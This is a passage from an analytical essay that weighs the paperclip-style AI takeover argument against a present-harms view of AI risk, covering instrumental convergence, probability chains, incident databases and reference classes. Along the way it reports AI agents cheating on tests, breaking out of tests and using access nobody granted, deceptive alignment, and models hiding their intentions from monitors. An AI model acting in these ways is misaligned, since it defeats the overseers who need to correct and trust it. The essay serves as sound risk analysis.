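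This is the most important uncertainty in the argument, and it has grown since 2025, because training on checkable tasks is also a likely source of the mathematical ability described above. In 2026, some agents cheated on their tests in ways nobody had asked for. That supports the modest claim that training can produce unintended goals, but cheating on a test is far less extreme than indifference to human survival.

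### Resources and shutdown

An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues as a means to something else. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals. Bostrom lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. For example, a machine that calculates digits of pi and one that makes paperclips would both benefit from more energy and computers.

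Gallow objects that something can be useful to have but not worth trying to get. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become one, because it would take a long time and they would probably fail. Likewise, whether an AI would seize resources depends on the time and effort required, the risks and the alternatives.

To test the thesis, Gallow supposed that an agent's desires are picked at random and asked what it would probably choose. Gallow found no general tendency towards survival, greater intelligence, better technology or more resources, but did find three weaker tendencies. The agent would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its current desires and give it more choices later. These tendencies can conflict, as Gallow explained in an online discussion of a draft, because an action that opens up more choices may also make the future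 less predictable. Gallow admitted having no idea which tendency would win in a particular case. The tendency to preserve desires is also open to dispute. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that rational pursuit of a goal does not require an agent to keep that goal.

Gallow acknowledges that the weak point is how the calculation picks desires. It assumes that knowing how much an agent likes one possible world reveals nothing about how much it likes any other. Such an agent might love a world with a million paperclips and hate an otherwise identical world with a million and one. Real goals are seldom so erratic, since an agent that wants paperclips, money or healthy patients will usually value similar worlds similarly, and resources help with many such goals. Gallow's result shows that rationality alone does not lead an agent to seize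 resources, but it is less informative about agents with the sort of goals people are likely to give them.

Other researchers have tried to prove the thesis by counting outcomes. Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a room where it can choose among nine other outcomes. If we know nothing about its preferences, each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so it avoids shutdown nine times out of ten. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general result, that keeping more options open is best for most ways of assigning rewards.

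Thorstad replies by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it can do things like count sheep. If Dreamland has 90 states and the room still has nine, the same counting implies that the agent would choose Dreamland about 91% of the time. Either designers can make AI safe by adding harmless imaginary states, or a sensible agent would see that the 90 states are all much the same, in which case counting states was never a good guide to its behaviour. Thorstad adds that a decent person who meets an old lady at a crossing does not become more likely to harm her as the number of possible crimes increases.

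This objection is weaker against Omohundro's chess robot than against the theorems, because the robot argument starts from a goal rather than a count. A robot that wants to play chess would find Dreamland as useless as being switched off. But its reason to stay on is only one consideration. If it also valued obeying its owners, as people value honesty as well as money, it might let them switch it off.

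Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers the best defence of the thesis. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and of probabilities for those outcomes, that it can bring about. On several versions of this definition, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position. But many positions cannot be ranked. Imagine ten possible outcomes and two positions:

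| | The agent can rule out one outcome; the other nine are equally likely | The agent can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that dislikes only one outcome | 100% chance of a good result | 92% |
| Agent that likes only one outcome | 11% | 25% |

An agent that is easy to please would choose the first position and one that is hard to please would choose the second, so nobody can predict an agent's choice without knowing something about its goals.

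The uncertainty mostly disappears if an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would do better to seek that power, unless the attempt would require great sacrifices or the agent expects to do very well without it. Tarsney thinks the thesis may predict relatively little in a world of many rivals, where even the strongest cannot hope for such power and trying to get it is dangerous. Bostrom made a similar point in 2012, that agents with competitors of similar strength might not find it worthwhile to acquire more power.

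The thesis is therefore much more convincing for a machine that could easily take over than for today's AI systems. It also follows that an AI's good behaviour while it is weak is limited evidence of how it would behave if it became strong.

### Overcoming resistance

Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might have no rivals and could thwart any attempt to stop it. Even a machine confined to an isolated computer might talk its handlers into releasing it. Omohundro expected a self-improving system to treat barriers as "problems to solve", and thought designers who tried to block each way round them would never finish, because the system would keep finding others.

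The strongest objection is that there would be many advanced systems rather than one. Understanding AI compares the situation to chess, where a person loses to the best program but has a fair chance with help from an equally good one. Companies earn more by running many copies of a model for different customers than by devoting all their computers to one, so people under attack from one system could ask others for help. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler questions the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single agent with a single goal, and expects a range of specialised services instead. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, Drexler assumes that someone will eventually build a dangerous general agent anyway, and hopes that superintelligent services will by then be available to protect people from it.

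This defence needs AI systems that do not share the attacker's faults. A thousand copies of one model have had the same training, so if one has acquired a dangerous goal, the others may have it too. Systems from competing developers would be safer to rely on, though developers who use similar methods may make similar mistakes. The chess comparison also assumes that attack and defence are equally difficult, but in computer security a defender has to protect every way in, and an attacker needs to find only one.

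People could also keep control by reserving the important decisions for themselves. *Understanding AI* suggests leaving tactics to machines and strategy to humans, much as a robotaxi steers itself while its passenger chooses the destination. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that competition would erode such arrangements, because systems that act without waiting for approval are faster and cheaper. Both are probably right about different settings, since a passenger loses nothing by naming a destination, but an army or a trading firm may lose a great deal by waiting for a person to decide.

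This premise has the least evidence of the five. Defeating everyone who would try to regain control would take more than breaking into a company's computers, and AI still depends on people to maintain its power stations and make its chips. The premise becomes more plausible as people hand more of that work over to AI.

### The objection that the story has too many steps

A story with many steps can seem convincing even when it is unlikely, because each step feels natural after the last. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument has six steps: (1) by 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents; (2) people will have strong incentives to build them; (3) aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive; (4) some misaligned agents will seek power over people; (5) this power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost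 control completely; and (6) that loss of control will be an existential catastrophe.

If each of the six steps has a probability of 0.8, the probability of all six is 0.8⁶, or about 0.26, so even someone who finds every step likely should think the catastrophe will probably not happen. If each has a probability of 0.3, the result is about 0.0007, so someone who is moderately sceptical about each step can dismiss the catastrophe almost entirely. The second result is about 360 times smaller than the first, which means the multiplication mostly magnifies whatever people already believed.

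Multiplying is correct only if each number is the probability of a step *given that the earlier steps have happened*. Carlsmith words the premises this way, as Thorstad notes. If people instead estimate each step separately, the product can be far too low, because the steps tend to be true or false together. Suppose two kinds of future are equally likely. In one, AI advances quickly and is hard to control, and each of six steps has a probability of 0.9. In the other, each step has a probability of 0.1. Averaged over both futures, each step has a probability of 0.5, and multiplying the six averages gives 1.6%. The true probability that all six steps happen is about 27%, nearly all of it from the first kind of future.

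There is good reason to expect some correlation of this sort, because greater capability makes resistance less likely to succeed, and more goals favour taking control when resistance is likely to fail. But some of the links are negative. Clumsy attempts by weak systems to gain power would warn people, who might then become much harder to overcome.

Another reply is that the paperclip story describes only one route by which humans could lose control. Salib and Goldstein think that even AI systems with fairly human goals could come into violent conflict with people over scarce resources, as people do with one another. Other writers imagine billions of AI systems gradually gaining more wealth and power than humanity, without any one of them taking over. Butterick expects a dominating AI to be "brutally stupid" and to work by manipulating people, much as online advertising does. If three such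 routes were independent and each had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 14%.

These alternatives strengthen the general worry but not the paperclip argument. Each needs its own evidence, and a long enough list of imaginary routes would make any disaster look probable. Safety can also come about in several ways, since the paperclip story fails if any necessary step fails. Pinker, too, has warned about a "chain of probabilities" that would have to multiply out, but he was discussing an evil genius who builds an army of robots and needs loyal, competent accomplices to keep the secret. Bostrom's programmers believe they are building something useful, so they have no secret to keep.

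## The argument that present harms are the better guide

Finding faults in the paperclip argument does not make recorded harms a good guide to future ones. That conclusion needs an argument of its own, and no single critic has set it out in full. Put together from several authors, it has four premises:

1. Documented harms are firmer evidence than scenarios.
2. The causes of today's harms will persist as AI spreads.
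3. Resource capture depends on unsupported assumptions about how freely AI systems will act and how little control people will keep.
4. Attention to resource capture draws effort away from people whom AI is harming now.

Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist known for research on bias in face recognition, and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch put documented harms ahead of scenarios. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest reasons for expecting AI to do harm in familiar ways. Like Richards and colleagues, they also think the machine takeover scenario rests on dubious assumptions. Richards and colleagues, Buolamwini and AlgorithmWatch all complain that talk of extinction diverts effort.

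That complaint may be a good reason to change what people work on, but it cannot make a forecast more accurate. Talk of extinction could take money away from wrongly accused claimants even if extinction were likely.

### Documented harms as evidence

*We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* (Buolamwini, 2023), an excerpt from the book *Unmasking AI* published in MIT Technology Review, lists police robots, self-driving cars that track pedestrians badly, and software that wrongly classes people as criminal suspects as existing harms. Buolamwini opposes putting AI into weapons because it could kill people, not because a superintelligent agent might threaten humanity on its own.

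Present harms leave records that people can examine, while the paperclip scenario is hypothetical and offers no events to investigate. Anyone can look up how long Detroit police held Robert Williams, and federal investigators could work out why Uber's test car did not stop for a pedestrian in Tempe.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that a survey asking AI scientists for the probability of human-level AI by 2030 only collects personal judgments, not measured frequencies like those from thousands of coin tosses. They call it false precision to multiply such a guess by a nearly infinite number of future people and rank the result above any harm to people alive today. They say that AlgorithmWatch also takes long-term risks seriously, and they object mainly to this way of ranking them.

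However, they describe a disaster scenario of their own, in which human rights violations erode democracy, countries lose the ability to cooperate, and nobody can deal with existential threats. They consider this about as plausible a path to the collapse of civilisation as misalignment. They may be right, but nobody has measured how often that chain of events occurs either, so anyone who dismissed scenarios on principle would have to dismiss this one too.

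In 2019 OpenAI held a dinner to discuss GPT-2, an early language model that it thought might be dangerous. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini went on behalf of Google to argue that this caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 did no damage, but in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* Carlini (2025) admits to having been right "for the wrong reasons". GPT-2 was harmless because it was incompetent, and the people who worried about later models had the better argument.

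Suppose one person believes that language models are harmless however capable they become, and another believes that they become dangerous once they are capable enough. Both would have predicted that GPT-2 would do no damage. Evidence should shift our confidence between two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than the other, so anyone who thought these two equally likely before GPT-2 came out should still have thought so afterwards. Similarly, Robodebt is not evidence about whether a superintelligence would seize resources, because a government could have made that mistake with averages either way.

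Documented harms are therefore firm evidence about systems with similar abilities in similar jobs, which include a lot of the software people will meet in the next few years. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor describe a list they helped compile of about 50 ways organisations use machine learning to predict what individuals will do and make decisions about them. Most rely on statistical techniques that are decades old. A welfare office that buys such a system next year can learn a great deal from the Rotterdam and Michigan cases, but they are much less useful to a laboratory testing an agent that can hack. It is also hard to infer the chance of a catastrophe from a record that contains none.

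### Whether the causes will persist

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. Such technologies transform society, but people remain in control of them and the effects take decades. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. The large gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

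If AI spreads in this way, institutions will decide what it does to people, as they did in the profiling cases. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the most important harms to include entrenched discrimination, worse working conditions, mass surveillance and concentrated power. These harms come from people and organisations using AI to advance their own interests, and that will presumably continue.

More complex models can also fail in ways that are harder to notice. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In old records, this helped the tool "predict" diagnoses that doctors had already made, but it didn't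 help with patients nobody had yet diagnosed.

Carlini adds an economic reason to expect more harm of this sort. Companies may use software even where people would do the job better, because it can run all day and doesn't need raises. Landlords already use models to screen tenants, and rejected applicants cannot find out why. Carlini thinks such mistakes could plausibly do a billion dollars of damage spread over a few hundred million people. Divided among 300 million, that is $3.33 each, which hardly anyone would go to court over.

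Better technology doesn't necessarily reduce the number of victims, because organisations may use it more. If software makes a million decisions a year and gets 5% of them wrong, it makes 50,000 mistakes. If a new version gets only 0.5% wrong but organisations use it for 20 million decisions a year, it makes 100,000 mistakes, twice as many as before, even though its error rate is ten times lower.

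Some causes of harm fade, though, and Narayanan and Kapoor's own history includes examples. Garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat operators and mines competed by neglecting safety until regulation made companies bear the cost of accidents. Among driverless car companies, the cautious Waymo has done best. The more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

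In most of these cases, investigators can easily trace an injury to a company. Social media is different because researchers still disagree about how much damage its recommendation algorithms do, and regulators have been slow to act. Automated profiling is probably closer to social media. People who never learn that a score lost them a job or a flat cannot complain about it, so the company that produced the score has little reason to improve it. The claim that today's causes will persist is therefore more convincing for profiling than for vehicles.

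Evidence of present harms does not rule out new causes of harm. A town still has kitchen fires after a refinery opens, but those fires do not reduce the risk of an accident at the refinery.

Expecting today's errors to persist is in some tension with expecting no takeover. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) argues that AI agents are much more capable than reliable, and that this gap protects people from a takeover for now. Skorburg worries more about the slower harm that could come from rebuilding human work around AI to make it reliable, but does not expect the gap to stay open. If agents become reliable, they will make fewer of the mistakes that the present-harms account predicts and lose one of the weaknesses that now make a takeover unlikely.

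### How Narayanan and Kapoor treat accidents and misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor hold the companies that build and use AI mainly responsible for preventing accidents. Customers will often avoid a product that keeps failing, and regulation should apply where that pressure isn't enough. They see three ways this could fail. Companies could race to deploy unsafe systems. One company could become so large that its mistakes are catastrophic, for example if a single agent controlled almost every consumer device and wiped people's data. An agent could also escape and copy itself, but they treat that as misalignment.

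Proponents of this argument call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" in an unusual sense. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. The asteroid YR4 posed a risk of this kind. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032, but it was either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled the matter. By contrast, an analyst who puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10% is uncertain about how events will unfold, and more observation is unlikely to settle that.

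Speculative risks can still be large. Suppose the assumptions behind the paperclip scenario have a 10% chance of being true, and the risk of catastrophe if they are is 20%. The overall risk is then 2%, the same as the asteroid's, which was high enough for astronomers to keep measuring. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this calculation because nobody has a sound basis for either number, but they agree that research should test the assumptions.

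Critics of the paperclip scenario most directly dispute the assumption that anyone would give power to a machine that takes instructions too literally. Suppose a company tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and the robot ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. The company would shut it down and redesign it. Organisations give a system important work only after it has behaved well in less important work, so a machine without common sense would never gain control of the world's resources.

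This is a good reply to the simplest version of Bostrom's story, in which the machine's odd goal shows in its ordinary behaviour. It works less well against deceptive alignment, in which a machine understands what its testers want and behaves accordingly until it has enough power to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals, use other AI systems to look for deception, and put further defences around the model in case deception goes undetected. Bostrom's supporters would answer that a superintelligence would defeat all of these. Whether detection improves faster than the ability to deceive is an open question, and the answer could differ between generations of models.

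A broader disagreement is about power. Both sides expect AI to become increasingly capable. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a capable enough system will gain power, so they concentrate on giving it good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead prevent it from gaining power, using methods from computer security and engineering such as giving a program only the access its task requires, making its actions reversible, and installing automatic cut-offs. These methods also work against accidents and human attackers.

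Their forecast could be right and still be a poor guide to the worst case. It excludes military AI, which is where Richards and colleagues found their example of a flawed system that could kill millions. It also describes only what they consider the median outcome, without giving probabilities, so someone who puts the chance of a takeover at 10% can agree that the median outcome does not include one.

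### Replies and revisions

Several critics object to the comparison with earlier technologies. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, argues that gradual effects don't prove AI is continuous with past technologies, because the effects may be gradual only at first. This is logically correct, although a gradual start does give people some time to learn. The reply also says that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct anyway.

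In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) thinks the whole debate depends on whether AI can learn to do everything a person can do, and sees no reason why it could not. The answer may determine whether people will still have jobs, but not whether they will keep control. A system that could do everything might still do only what its owners asked, and one with large gaps in its abilities could be dangerous if it was good at hacking.

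Another reply, *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?*, argues that the future Narayanan and Kapoor describe would be highly abnormal, since machines would take over much of the work people do now. This is mostly a dispute about the word "normal". Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had already said in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the word does not mean mundane or predictable.

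The most useful challenge came from the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted that AI would change the job market slowly but was much more worried about its use in cyberattacks and biological weapons. In their answer, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology. They instead base their case for safety from misuse on defenders keeping up with attackers. For instance, programs that search for software flaws have outperformed people for years, and although anyone can download them, they became mainly tools of defence. But they also recall that early computer worms briefly upset the balance between attackers and defenders completely, and they think AI might do so again.

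The concession should apply to misaligned agents too. An agent that has got onto a network can act at once, however slowly hospitals and law firms adopt AI. The history of electricity may be a good guide to how soon AI will change most workplaces, but slow adoption gives little protection against an agent that nobody chose to deploy.

In 2026 the authors changed some of their views. In July, Narayanan told a machine-learning conference in Seoul, in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), that the framework was correct and useful unless a future discontinuity occurred, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research and so speeds up its own development. This is a substantial condition, because many people who fear resource capture expect recursive self-improvement to happen.

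Reports then emerged that OpenAI's agents had broken out of their tests. In September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that their original essay had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing. They also said they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking because they had underplayed how uneven its abilities are.

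These admissions weaken the paperclip-fetching example, which depends on a badly behaved system failing its early tests without doing harm. Testing protects the public only if the company can contain the system it is testing. At Hugging Face, agents did the damage during testing, using access that nobody had granted them.

Kapoor and Narayanan still regard the incidents as primarily a security problem. They say known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and that companies would do more good by spending extra money on control than on alignment. They do not think a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself, and would rather identify specific dangers, such as cyberattacks, and defend against each. But they no longer suggest that ordinary precautions will be enough. They expect people to be able to control more capable agents only with adequate investment in new methods.

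They also believe the incidents support their prediction that AI's dangers will develop continuously. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they did. This is encouraging, but investigators are more likely to find agents that hide badly. An agent that hid its actions well would not appear in the record, so the clumsiness of the agents that were caught is weaker evidence about the others than it seems.

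In November Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani announced a research organisation called STABL to study such questions. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe alignment as only one part of the defences society needs and resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, as the most neglected part. They also plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents had written. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, the recent advances in mathematics are weaker evidence of how soon AI could run its own research programme. The tests are worth repeating often, because a change in the results would undermine a condition their framework depends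 on.

### Whether people will have chances to intervene

Richards and colleagues make a different case against resource capture. They point out that one species has driven another to extinction by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consuming it, or by changing its environment. They argue that AI can do none of these, because people supply its electricity and chips, machines cannot hunt us, and people control AI's effect on the climate. In their view, a superintelligence would presumably want to preserve people, much as we have reason to preserve the plants that produce our oxygen.

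An AI's dependence on people is a weaker safeguard than this suggests. Farmers depend on their animals without giving them control of the farm. Similarly, an AI that needed people to maintain power stations would have a reason to keep some people alive and working, but not to leave them in charge. Permanent loss of human control would count as an existential catastrophe on the usual definition, even if nobody died.

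Richards and colleagues also use an example that partly weakens their argument. In the Late Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and is thought to have contributed to the loss of three-quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than plants. They use this to show that intelligence does not decide which species survives. It also shows that something can cause mass extinction as a side effect, without hostility or hunting, as in the paperclip story. Their discussion of environmental change covers AI's carbon emissions but not a machine that covers the land with factories.

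The more practical argument is that each major step towards a fully automated supply chain would give people a chance to stop. These steps would take time, because robotics is advancing more slowly than software. If an AI tried to manipulate people into building what it needed, society could respond as it does to phishing, with training and protective software.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this reasoning the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument and treat it as one of the three most popular arguments against worrying about existential risk from AI. The two sides disagree about what happens after people find a problem. In the paper's summary of the opposing case, people do discover that the AI is not doing what they intended, but it resists their attempts to correct it.

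A checkpoint helps only if people notice it, agree to act and are still able to. The industrial steps that Richards and colleagues list would be easy to notice, since nobody could build a fully automated mine in secret. Agreeing to act is harder, because each step would make somebody money. A country might also fear that if it stopped, it would lose to one that went on, and it would have the same fear at the next checkpoint. A long series of checkpoints gives less protection than it appears to if the same motive can lead people to ignore all of them.

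The argument is still a reason to doubt a sudden takeover by machines like today's. It is also a better basis for policy than a general assurance that people will cope, because governments could decide in advance what to do at each step.

### The distraction argument

In a passage that the newsletter AIPressRoom reposted, Buolamwini objects that treating hypothetical harms as more important than existing ones shifts resources and lawmakers' attention away from the existing ones. Buolamwini adds that companies that claim to fear extinction could prove it by not releasing the tools they say could cause it. Richards and colleagues argue that attention to risks is limited because governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers have limited time, and people tend to copy one another's worries. They note that societies already give some existential risks low priority, spending little on stopping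 asteroids because a strike is unlikely and other problems are more pressing.

The complaint has taken a new form since the incidents of 2026. In an interview published by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf calls the story of rogue machines a distraction from OpenAI's responsibility. Khlaaf thinks the story suits the company because it shifts blame to the models and makes them look extremely powerful.

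Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument from sources such as a 2023 editorial in Nature and remarks by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru. On their reading, it attributes four effects to talk of existential risk:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation.
- It lets AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
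- It leads politicians to concentrate on laws for future AI.

Another premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from real harms. The conclusion follows logically from the premises, so whether the argument succeeds depends on whether they are true.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the claim about hype. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry. Extra investment could also pay for work on present harms. Executives were prominent among the signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction, but so were academics, politicians and members of civil society groups. One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letter calling for a pause, so the paper is not neutral, but their demand for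 evidence of cause and effect is still fair.

These replies do not answer the simpler argument from scarcity, which does not depend on hype or powerful executives. To test that argument, we would need to know how people would otherwise have spent their time and money. Loi and colleagues report that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. People like Pepita Ceelie lose out only if some of that money would have gone to them. A donor who gives out of fear of extinction might otherwise have funded pandemic research or given nothing.

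The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how news headlines affect public concern about AI in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They showed people headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then measured their concerns. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Overall, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

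This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make the public forget about biased software, but it doesn't test the effects on funding and legislation. Survey respondents can easily worry about both risks at once, while parliamentary committees have limited time and foundations have limited money. A reader's reaction to a few headlines is also weak evidence of what years of lobbying would do. A better test would track which bills legislators dropped, or which grants foundations cut, as interest in existential risk grew.

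The limited evidence on legislation does not suggest a general shortage of attention. Narayanan and Kapoor report that American state legislatures considered 700 AI-related bills in 2024, the year after the extinction statement, and passed dozens of them. The total does not show how many of the bills concerned present harms, or how many more there might otherwise have been. In Europe, the official reasons for postponing the rules on high-risk systems did not concern superintelligence.

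Policies for the two problems can conflict even when both get enough attention. A government might restrict the release of downloadable models to keep dangerous systems from people who would misuse them. Richards and colleagues warn that this could make it harder to inspect AI systems and prevent monopolies. Narayanan and Kapoor add that concentrating AI in a few companies would leave everyone exposed to the same flaws. Someone who thinks superintelligence is close may accept these drawbacks, so in this case the forecast does affect people now.

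According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against drastic measures does not apply to laws on existing harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend mandatory reporting of AI failures and protection for whistleblowers, and hope that people with very different beliefs about AI's future can agree on both.

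## What incident records and expert forecasts can show

Public counts of AI failures depend heavily on what journalists choose to write about, so mandatory reporting would be a big improvement. These counts are still the nearest thing AI has to national injury statistics. Catastrophes that have never happened can't be counted, so people who worry about them rely on forecasts.

### Who counts AI incidents

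The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the best-known collection, the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, usually with a link to a news story, and editors decide whether to add it. Grey and Segerie report that the database had passed 1,000 incidents by September 2025, including crashes of driverless cars, biased hiring and lending, leaks of personal data and targeted misinformation.

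The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a monitor that automatically searches news articles for AI incidents. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort entries in the AI Incident Database by type of risk and severity of harm. Sorting makes the database easier to analyse but cannot add incidents that are missing from it.

The OECD defines an AI incident broadly, as any event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of AI leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*). A system can therefore cause an incident while working as its designers intended. If an event could plausibly have led to such harm but did not, the OECD calls it a hazard.

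A series of events can count as one incident, so Michigan's roughly 44,000 false fraud findings could be a single entry, and so could one faked video. Ranking harms by the number of entries ignores how many people each incident affected.

### Harms that never make the news

A harm enters incident records only if someone notices it, learns that AI was involved and gets the story published. A crash between a driverless car and a cyclist can meet all three conditions within hours. People who lose a benefit may assume the decision was correct, or never find out that software played a part in it.

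Suppose that in one year software wrongly refuses benefits to 10,000 people and driverless cars injure 20. If one in 20 of the refused claimants finds out about the software, and newspapers report one in 100 of those cases, they report five refusals. If they also report 15 of the 20 car injuries, a database built from their reports would contain three times as many car injuries as refusals, although refusals were 500 times as common.

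A better way to find wrongful refusals that went unnoticed is to check an agency's own files, as Michigan eventually did. A random sample would be enough. If auditors re-examined 500 refusals and found 50 wrong, they could estimate that about 10% of all refusals were wrong, whether or not anyone had complained.

Trends in press-based counts are also hard to interpret. If newspapers write twice as much about AI, the number of recorded incidents could double without any increase in harm. One well-documented case in a database is enough to show that a kind of harm exists, but the databases cannot show how frequent it is because they do not record how often people used the same systems safely.

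For AI agents, the bias works in both directions. Stories about "rogue AI" attract readers, so the press will probably cover most of the cases it hears about. But a company whose agent misbehaves during a test may have the only evidence, and it can choose not to disclose it.

Even when an incident is published, its cause may remain unclear. Ezell and colleagues point out that existing databases rely on voluntary reports, which usually leave out sensitive information such as an agent's written reasoning or the sites it visited. An agent that sends a customer's private data to a stranger may have obeyed a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, misunderstood the customer or had too much access, and each explanation calls for a different remedy. When one of OpenAI's agents cheated on a programming test, the plan appeared in its written reasoning. Without such records, investigators may be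 unable to tell an accident from the pursuit of an unintended goal, which is the point on which the two accounts differ.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep activity logs and make them available to investigators, much as airlines do after a crash. They also cite research in which penalising a model for thinking about cheating could lead it to hide its intentions while it kept misbehaving, so even these logs could be misleading.

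### What ten clean years prove

Some people are reassured that AI has not yet caused a catastrophe. How reassured they should be depends on how long AI has gone without causing one and how likely that would have been if the danger were real.

Suppose catastrophes happen independently at a constant average rate of *r* a year. The probability of ten years without one is e^(−10*r*), which falls to 5% when *r* is ln(20)/10, or about 0.3. Ten years without a catastrophe therefore rule out rates above 0.3 a year at 95% confidence, meaning that any higher rate would have produced such a decade less than 5% of the time. But 0.3 a year is about one catastrophe every three years, and hardly anyone believes the rate is that high. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 a year at the same confidence would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

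A clean decade also does little to settle a disagreement between more moderate positions. Suppose one person puts the risk at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.01%. The first would expect a clean decade about 90% of the time and the second about 99.9% of the time. After a clean decade, an observer who initially thought the two equally likely to be right should give the first a 47.5% chance of being right, down from 50%.

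For AI, even the weak limit of 0.3 is too low, because the systems have changed so much. If the risk doubled every year, the total over the ten years would be only about twice the risk in the last year. A clean record would then be compatible with a rate of up to 1.5 in the last year and 3 in the next.

Anyone who looks back over human history will find that humanity has survived, however dangerous that history was. This is a reason not to treat survival as an ordinary safety record when judging the risk of extinction, though philosophers disagree about how much it should reduce our confidence in that record.

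Near misses are more informative because there are more of them. An airline that has never had a fatal crash can still learn a lot from how often its aircraft come too close together. The AI equivalents are events that the OECD calls hazards, which few people outside AI companies can see.

### Choosing the reference class

People often estimate the chance of a new event from a reference class, a set of past cases that seem similar. This is hard to do for AI because it belongs to many classes. It is a general-purpose technology like electricity, the subject of predictions of doom, and perhaps a new competitor for humanity.

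Laplace's rule of succession shows how much this choice can matter. If something happened in *s* of *n* past cases, the rule puts the probability that it will happen in the next case at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The numbers below are invented.

| Reference class | Past cases | Disasters | Estimate for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions that the world would end | 200 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Technologies that transformed the economy | 20 | 0 | 4.5% |
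| Species that met a more capable competitor | 10 | 6 | 58% |

The highest estimate is more than 100 times the lowest, though the calculation uses no information about AI itself. The 0.5% and 4.5% estimates differ only because their classes contain different numbers of cases, since neither class contains a disaster. Someone could get almost any estimate by choosing which class to use and how finely to divide it.

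A good reference class shares the cause of harm with the case being forecast. Earlier welfare-fraud models are therefore a very good class for a new welfare-fraud model. Electricity may be a good class for forecasting how fast AI is adopted, but it is a poor one for forecasting whether a capable agent would resist shutdown, because electricity has no goals. Competing species have something like goals, but they evolved to survive and reproduce, whereas companies train AI systems to do what customers want.

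None of these classes is good enough to determine the chance of resource capture. The most sensible response is to try several and treat the spread between their estimates as a measure of ignorance. Picking the lowest estimate and calling it cautious would be a mistake.

### A common harm and a remote catastrophe

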